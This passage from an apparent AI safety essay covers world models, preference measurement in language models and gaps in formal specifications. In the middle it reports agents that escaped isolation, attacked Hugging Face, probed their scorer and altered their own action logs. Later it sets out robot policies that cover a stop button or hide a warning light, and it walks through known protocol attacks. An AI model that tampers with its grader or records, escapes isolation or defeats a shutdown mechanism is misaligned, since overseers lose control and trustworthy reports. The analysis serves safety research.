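The strongest theoretical result concerns beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and training. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent takes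 a goal as input and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, written in linear temporal logic like the stop-button formula. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot slips on a wet ramp. We give it the goal of driving onto the ramp 100 times and slipping either at most 20 times or more than 20 times, and it shows which side it has picked by its first action. A good agent picks the likelier side. We raise the threshold until the agent switches sides, and if that happens at 30, the chance of slipping is about 30%. Nobody has to look inside the agent. The recovered probability differs from the true probability P by at most

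√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one at goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and the robot slips half the time, the error in the agent's model is at most 0.1. If the agent does as well at goals 100 times longer, the error is at most 0.01. So an agent that can handle very long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the robot's brakes fail once in a thousand stops, the failure rate extracted from the agent with 101 sub-goals can be wrong by 0.006, so a model with no brake failures would be within the bound. The earlier proof about 1,000 steps needed an error of about one in 100,000, which this bound would guarantee only for goals with about 40 million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether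 plans are safe. An extracted model could help where nobody can write a world model by hand, but it might leave out the rare failures that a safety proof has to account for.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate given by the theorem's bound, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random, though the models recovered from agents that choose at random are less accurate. Both extensions bring the theorem closer to language models, which usually generate words partly at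 random and have access only to the text they are given.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent plans with it, since a giant table listing a good action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. An agent that aims only at the next state doesn't need a model of the world, because it only has to know which action is most likely to reach that state. Its choices therefore don't determine the probabilities themselves.

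The theorem also does not reveal an agent's goals, because the experimenter supplies them. Suppose a robot always avoids ramps. It may predict that it would slip, or its designer may have penalized it for using them. If we know either the robot's goal or its beliefs, its behavior is evidence about the other. We start out knowing neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model that may have picked up goals in training.

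### When a system counts as an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that can find a system's goals without assuming them. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse can step left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns to step left, that is evidence that it was trying to reach the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly will not change if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

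Kenton and colleagues conclude that, for most systems trained by reward, the training process passes the test for being an agent but the finished network generally doesn't, because its weights no longer change. A thermostat fails for a similar reason. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers together pass the test, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

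Language models complicate this because a user can tell them in plain words that the world has changed, and a model with fixed weights can then act differently, much as a person would. It might respond to some changes and ignore others, so an experimenter would learn more by finding out which consequences affect its behavior than by only deciding whether it is an agent.

### Preferences in language models

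Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. They then fitted an average utility and a variance for each outcome to these choices, so that the outcome with the higher average in a pair was usually the one chosen.

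Larger models behaved more like utility maximisers. They less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function allows. Choosing at random between each pair would produce such cycles in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Larger models also gave gambles a utility closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

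Mazeika and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple predictor that reads a network's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probe's estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some of the most direct evidence that a trained network contains something like a utility function, but a network can contain information without using it to make choices. Richens and colleagues also warn that when researchers train a probe, it can be unclear whether the structure they find is in the network or in the probe.

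Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This result bears on shutdown and correction, but the researchers say it does not show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect what models do. They first confirmed the earlier finding, as rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the results without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts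 of the prompt.

| Difference between two prompts | How often judges preferred the first, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. This is hard to explain if the models maximise the utilities they report. If a model is indifferent to effort, a maximiser would do its best for any outcome it values at all, and a plea for effort wouldn't help. If it prefers to avoid effort, a maximiser would work harder for the outcome it values more. The models may not have believed the competition was real, but mentioning a harmful cause made their work worse, so a promised consequence can affect their work. The plea may have worked partly by producing longer texts,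 which the judges tended to prefer.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested beliefs and preferences together. They gave versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 descriptions of patients. Each model estimated the probability of a disease and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which penalties for errors and deferrals would best explain the choices. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is 30%, the average penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.5 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent decision-maker defers.

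The models' choices matched their best-fitting costs in 61–82% of cases, but matched the costs they reported in only 24–60%. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the fitted costs explain the models' choices, because some models deferred almost every time, and a near-zero cost of deferring is enough to fit that pattern.

The same experiment raised a more serious problem. In a modelled agent, beliefs and utilities are separate, so better information should change its choices but not its values. When Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probabilities, their choices became much more consistent, but the costs implied by those choices also changed. Predictions that assumed fixed costs had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement.

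Other studies have found similar gaps. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences fitted to models' answers did not reliably predict their choices in the last round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This evidence is less direct because the models were not reporting their own preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already reported, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, significant limitations in using surveys to measure a model's cultural values.

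Large language models can give consistent answers about what they prefer, but there is much less evidence that these preferences guide their other behavior. A utility function based on those answers is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting how a model would treat its shutdown button.

### Agents that studied their scorer

Ring and Orseau argued that a reward maximiser with a delusion box would use it. The same reasoning suggests that a capable maximiser will manipulate the source of its reward when this yields more reward than doing the task. This prediction can be compared with cases of reward hacking, in which a trained system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

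In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the program that would score them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. At least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful alterations.

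This looks a lot like the prediction, especially because the agents acted on a false belief about the scorer, as a planning agent would. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer checked for, but they believed they couldn't simply submit them because the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Other details fit less well. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do this. Even if it believes it has already failed, and so risks nothing by helping, it still gains nothing. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

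The same behavior could also come from a mechanism without a goal of scoring well. If investigating the grader often led to high scores in training, the agent may have learned to do so whenever a task looks impossible. It wouldn't need to represent its score or compare plans by it. This agent would behave like a maximiser when a task is impossible and the grader is within reach, but its habit might persist even if nobody was keeping score, when a maximiser would stop investigating the grader.

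Developers could deter a system that maximises its score from tampering by making tampering likely to lower that score, but this might have little effect on a system that tampers out of habit unless they train it further.

METR inferred the motive partly from what the agents wrote as they reasoned. This evidence is useful but calls for some caution, because the models in the medical experiments described the costs behind their own choices poorly. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

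### Evidence that would establish the mechanism

Experimenters could start with the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. They would give agents an impossible task in a sealed simulation, with a scorer the agents could access. They would truthfully tell some agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, others that it also reads the record of their actions, and the rest that nobody will keep score. Agents that pursue the score should submit a fake answer in the first case, try to make their record look legitimate in the second, and leave the scorer alone in the third. Agents acting from a simple habit would probe the scorer in much the same way in all three. The experimenters would need to write down their predictions before the test, because it is easy to find a utility function that fits the results afterwards.

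Such a test couldn't settle the question alone, because a large enough collection of habits can imitate a planner in any finite set of tests. Researchers would also have to find where the network represents the score it expects, change that representation, and check whether the agent's plans change to match. The probes in *Utility Engineering* offer a starting point. If they measure something that motivates a model, raising the utility of an outcome inside the network should make the model choose that outcome more often and write better essays to get it.

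Training records could show where the behavior came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. A developer could train copies of a model with and without the suspect runs and compare how often they tamper with a scorer. But the same runs could teach either a goal or a habit, so the developer would still need the other tests to tell which the model had learned.

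Theorems about utility maximisers would describe something real in a trained model if a single change inside the network altered its stated preferences, its effort and its treatment of the scorer together. If researchers had to change each one separately, a single utility function would probably be the wrong description, and they would do better to study the separate habits.

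## How a correct proof can be about the wrong property

Even if researchers could show that a system matches its model exactly, they could still prove the wrong property about the model. This can happen with a model as small as the stop-button robot's.

### Two bad policies that pass

The designer's policy halts the robot while someone is pressing the button, moves it otherwise, and never touches the cover. It satisfies G(pressed → X halted), meaning that the robot is halted one step after every press.

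A covering policy also halts the robot when someone presses the button, but otherwise it keeps the robot moving and puts the cover on. Nobody is pressing the button at the start, so the robot covers it at the first step. A person who reaches for the button during that step is too late, because the model has no state in which the button is both pressed and covered. From then on the robot keeps moving with the cover on. Only two states are reachable, and nobody is pressing the button in either, so the formula can't fail, which logicians call holding vacuously.

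The designer could add a requirement that a press always remains possible:

AG EF pressed

The notation comes from computation tree logic, which describes the different ways a run can continue from each state. A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path", while G and F still mean "always" and "eventually". The formula requires that, from every state the system can reach, at least one path leads to someone pressing the button. Linear temporal logic can't express this, because its formulas describe one run at a time. The closest it comes is G F pressed, which would require the person to press the button infinitely often.

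The designer's policy meets the new requirement because someone is already pressing in states 2 and 4, and states 1 and 3 can both lead to state 2. The covering policy fails as soon as the cover is on.

Suppose the robot also has a warning light that comes on when its battery overheats, and the person in charge watches this light to know when to press the button. A light-hiding policy treats the button as the designer's policy does, but hangs a cloth over the light. The model doesn't include the light, so this policy has the same four states and eight transitions as the designer's and passes both checks. The button works and is uncovered, but the person doesn't know when to press it.

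The designer can repair this too, by adding the light to the model and requiring that it stay visible. But each repair depended on a fact that no proof had supplied. Someone had to realise first that the robot might prevent presses instead of obeying them, and then that this person relies on a light. Even the requirement about presses is weaker than it looks, because a robot that lifted the cover for one step in every thousand would satisfy it.

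### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

The same thing has happened in computer security. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that lets two computer users confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key but only Alice can decrypt it. If everyone already has the right public keys, the protocol comes down to three messages:

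1. Alice picks a random number, Na, and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob picks a random number of his own, Nb, and sends both numbers to Alice, encrypted with her key.
3. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted with his key.

Only Bob could have decrypted Na, so when Alice gets it back, she seems entitled to conclude that she is talking to Bob. Bob can reason the same way about Nb.

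In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol using a logic for working out what each party may believe after each message. Their method, now known as BAN logic, supported the conclusion that Alice and Bob could treat the two numbers as shared secrets. They said that they were studying the beliefs of trustworthy parties and had not tried to deal with an untrustworthy one.

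Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed what an untrustworthy user could do. Suppose Ivan is a legitimate user with his own public key, and Alice decides to contact him.

1. Alice sends Ivan Na and her name, encrypted with Ivan's key.
2. Ivan decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob in Alice's name.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted with Alice's key. Ivan can't read the reply, but he forwards it to Alice.
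4. Alice finds Na in it, as she expected, and assumes that Nb came from Ivan. She sends Nb back to him, encrypted with his key.
5. Ivan decrypts Nb and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's key.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts payment orders from anyone who knows both numbers, Ivan can empty Alice's account.

The attack works only if Alice chooses to contact Ivan. An outsider who controls the entire network but isn't a user can't start it, because no honest user would encrypt anything with his key. Paulson (2022) says in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the 1978 paper was written with this weaker intruder in mind. Anderson and Bond say that Needham and Schroeder claimed only that a related protocol of theirs protected honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. So the public-key protocol may well have done what its inventors intended. But by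 the 1990s people wanted to do business over the internet, where anyone can be an insider.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe added a dishonest insider to the model and checked two properties with the FDR model checker. The first, that Alice completes a session with Bob only if Bob took part, held. The second, that Bob completes a session with Alice only if Alice was trying to talk to Bob, failed, and FDR produced the attack as a counterexample. If Lowe had checked only the first property, his proof would have been correct, but he would have missed the attack.

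The fix is to include Bob's name in the encrypted part of the second message. When Ivan forwards that message to Alice, she finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops. FDR found no attack on the fixed protocol in a small system with one session between two honest users, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this one.

His proof leaves out the four steps in which users fetch each other's keys, where an intruder can replay old keys whose secrets have leaked. Lowe knew about that attack and considered it easy to prevent. Like most work of this kind, the proof also assumes perfect encryption. Paulson defends this assumption, arguing that no protocol could be secure without it. The assumption is reasonable for finding attacks like Ivan's, but it can hide attacks that depend on how a protocol uses its encryption.

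### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a widely used standard for protecting Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan et al., 2005) formally proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets the phone and the router be sure of each other's identity. Other researchers had separately proved that the encryption of ordinary data is secure, provided that the sender never reuses a packet number with the same key.

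In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that makes a phone do exactly that:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero, and replies with the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the reply. Meanwhile, the phone starts sending encrypted data and counting its packets.
3. The router concludes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
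4. The phone installs the same key again and resets its counter to zero, so its next packets reuse the earlier numbers.

Reusing a packet number with the same key is dangerous because the two together determine a stream of random-looking bits. The phone compares each bit of a message with the stream and sends 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the attacker knows that one packet contains 1010. The phone sends 1100, and the attacker recovers the stream by comparing 1010 with 1100. If the phone then uses the same stream to encrypt a secret message and sends 0101, the attacker compares 0101 with 0110 and recovers the message, 0011.

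*Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that its attacks violate none of the properties proved for the WPA2 handshake in 2005. The attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate anyone in the handshake. But the proof did not model when a device should install the key, so it could not rule out a device installing the same key twice. The missing property was that no device ever encrypts two packets with the same key and packet number.

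Following the standard closely made devices more vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS ignored the repeated third message, which violated the standard but protected them from this version of the attack. A remark in the standard suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it. Some Linux and Android devices did so, and when the third message was repeated, they installed a key of all zeros, which anyone could guess. Vanhoef found the flaw while finishing another paper, when he was reading code, came across the function that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if a program called it twice.

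The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the proof was probably correct, but that apparently nobody had studied the handshake and the encryption together. He thought this was because combined protocols are close to the limit of what people can reason about. A commenter replied that combining the proofs would have been easy if the standards body had asked for it.

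Later events supported Green. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the pair found new variants of the attack that bypassed both. One variant exploited a power-saving sleep mode, which hardly looks relevant to security. Three years after the first attack, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show these attacks, working from a standard of more than 3,000 pages. They had to drop the assumption of perfect encryption and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. They then proved that some of the later countermeasures keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic.

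### Rabin's cipher and MIRI's two reasons

MIRI drew a similar lesson for AI in its 2013 *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, which opens with an encryption system that Michael Rabin devised in 1979. The recipient multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to reverse this could also find the secret primes efficiently, which experts believe is infeasible when n is large. Nobody has proved this, so the claim that the system was "provably secure" depended on an assumption.

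Ron Rivest soon pointed out a second weakness. Suppose an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. With n = 77, the attacker squares 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user can't tell which one the attacker started with. If the user answers 32, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the secret primes are 11 and 7. An answer of 45 also reveals the primes. If the answer is 10 or 67, the attacker can try again with another number.

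Rabin's proof and Rivest's attack both rely on the fact that any way to decrypt messages can be used to find the primes. Rabin used this fact to show that decryption must be hard for an outsider. Rivest noticed that the user can already decrypt messages and might do so for a stranger, who could then find the primes.

According to MIRI, no proof provides certainty about a real system, because the formal requirements may leave out something that matters or the proof may contain a mistake. Its example of a mistake is a digital signature scheme whose inventors published a security proof in 2007. Others broke the scheme two years later, and the fault turned out to be an undetected error in a four-page proof.

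Proof assistants have greatly reduced the second problem, errors in the proof itself, which may already have been the lesser one. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collects many flawed mathematical proofs and finds that the theorem was usually true anyway, though he says the evidence is anecdotal. Proof assistants don't help with the first problem, proving the wrong property, because they check a proof the same way whether or not the property is useful.

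MIRI expected the first problem to be worse for AI than for security, since describing a "friendly" AI involves a lot of philosophy. It still considered proofs essential, and claimed that an AI nobody had proved correct definitely wouldn't work. The history of cryptography doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that proofs can miss attacks, but provides little evidence about how many unproved systems are safe.

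### Checking the property before trusting the proof

Engineers can detect the covering policy automatically by replacing "the robot is halted at the next step" with something impossible and running the model checker again. If the formula still holds, it holds only because nobody can press the button. This vacuity check is easy to run, but somebody has to interpret the result. For example, "Whenever the grid's reserve is empty, an alarm sounds" also holds vacuously if the reserve never runs out, which is desirable. The check would also miss the light-hiding policy, since people can press that robot's button and it does halt.

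To catch that policy, someone has to think about what the button is for. Winikoff (2019), in *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, proposes a systematic way to do this. The designer starts with a broad aim in plain English, such as "do not harm", and asks how the system could violate it. Using knowledge of the setting and the system's goals, the designer then asks how each violation could come about, and repeats this until every answer is specific enough to write in temporal logic. The negations of these answers are the properties to verify. At each stage, the designer also checks whether avoiding all the listed problems would be enough to achieve the aim.

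Winikoff's example is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. Harm could come from poor health, which could result from too little food or drink, or from missing or wrong medicine. Too little food means fewer than three meals a day, so one property is that at each mealtime the person is eating or the robot is about to remind them. Asking whether the list is complete then shows that health also requires exercise and company. For the stop-button robot, a designer would begin with "the person can't stop it in time" and ask how that could happen. An obvious answer would be that the button is covered. Another would be that the person doesn't know there is a problem, which would lead the designer to consider the light.

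The example also shows how the final formulas can omit a requirement. Only one formula in the final list covers medicine, and it requires any medicine the robot issues to match any medicine prescribed. A robot that never issues medicine satisfies it vacuously, although Winikoff had identified missing medicine as one of the dangers. The formula is also too strong, because if a doctor prescribes two different medicines, issuing either one violates it. The reminders protect the person's health only if the person acts on them. Winikoff assumes this for simplicity and admits that the assumption is unrealistic.

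He presents the method as an early sketch and asks whether anyone but its author can use it in practice. Its main advantage is that someone has to write down the reasoning, so a reviewer can find a gap like the one about medicine.

Another way to find gaps is to build faulty systems on purpose and see whether the specification rejects them.

| Policy | Halted after every press | A press always remains possible |
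|---|---|---|
| Designer's | passes | passes |
| Ignores the button | fails | passes |
| Covers the button | passes | fails |
| Hides the warning light | passes | passes |
| Never moves again | passes | passes |

The two requirements catch different faults, so both are worth keeping. But the last two policies pass everything, so the specification also needs a requirement about the light and another about getting work done.

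This kind of test has worked on real formal methods. In 1990 a critic named Nessett used BAN logic to "prove" the security of a protocol that obviously reveals its key. The logic's inventors replied that they assume nobody discloses a key, which made plain an assumption that readers might have missed. Cremers and colleagues removed the countermeasures from their model and confirmed that the known attacks appeared. Testing a robot with cut wires would have exposed the mistake in Nayebi's score for a working off switch. The method's weakness is that somebody has to think of each fault. Nobody would have tested the 2005 model of the handshake with a phone that installs its key twice unless they already suspected that this mattered.

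### Specifications that machines write

The proposals for AI-assisted verification described earlier would have AI systems help write specifications as well as proofs. People usually notice when a machine-written specification is too strict, because the proof fails, but the proof still succeeds if the specification is too weak. Suppose a language model specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

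Automatic provers can make the problem worse because they succeed more often on weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy. Suppose 20% of a model's specifications are too weak, and the prover succeeds on 90% of those but only 30% of the adequate ones. Out of 100 specifications, it proves 18 weak ones and 24 adequate ones, so 43% of the proved programs have a specification that is too weak, more than twice the original rate.

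The number of successful proofs is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the specifications. A better method would be to test each specification on a collection of correct and incorrect outputs, and count how often it rejects a correct one or accepts an incorrect one. This is fairly easy for sorting, because anyone can recognise a badly sorted list. It is harder for an AI system that manages a power grid or advises a government, because people may disagree about which outcomes are bad, and the collection would include only outcomes that somebody had thought of.

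### Whether agent models help

Simplified agent models should help with this problem in one respect, because they direct attention to what an agent would gain. Covering the button is an obvious move for an agent that scores points for finished deliveries, since each press delays it, though the same policy looks like a strange malfunction in a table of states. Hiding the light would have the same effect. A causal influence diagram could reveal this if it had an arrow from the robot's actions to what the person knows, and another from there to the presses. Work on utility indifference also identified an agent that obeys its button but lets it decay, which neither of the formulas above would rule out.

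But a model includes an influence only if someone draws the arrow for it. Many of the models represent the human only as a probability of pressing the button, or as a player who receives certain information by assumption, so they have no place for a warning light. Researchers who work with these models for years could come to think of safe shutdown as mainly a matter of how the agent treats its button, and might stop looking for other ways a person can lose control.

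The Wi-Fi case shows that this danger is real. Secrecy and authentication are the standard goals for such a protocol, and a proof of both appeared in 2005. Vanhoef remarks that, given the proofs and the lack of attacks, one would assume the design was secure. The flaw went unnoticed for 12 more years, though nobody knows whether people would have looked harder without the proof. In the Needham-Schroeder case, by contrast, formal modeling helped, because a model that included a dishonest insider could produce an attack that people had missed for 17 years.

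On this evidence, agent models are safer as a source of faults than as a source of specifications. Even a crude model that produces a bad policy gives engineers another fault to test against, but if a model produces a list of requirements, the list may look complete when it isn't.

Researchers could test this by giving many teams of engineers the same description of a delivery robot and asking them to write its safety properties. Some teams would first study agent models, others would use Winikoff's questions, and the rest would have only the robot's documentation. Each team would also estimate what share of harmful designs its properties would reject.

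Meanwhile, people who had seen none of the teams' work would collect harmful designs. They would take some from accident reports and produce others by training simulated robots to finish deliveries without interruption. They would leave out designs from papers about agent models, because those would give one group an unfair advantage. They would also include some harmless designs, because otherwise a specification that rejected every design would win.

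The models would be reducing the risk if the teams that studied them let fewer harmful designs through without rejecting more of the harmless ones, and adding to it if those teams let just as many through but were more confident in their properties. Harmful designs that every team missed would be worth studying separately, because they would show what kind of knowledge none of these methods supplies.
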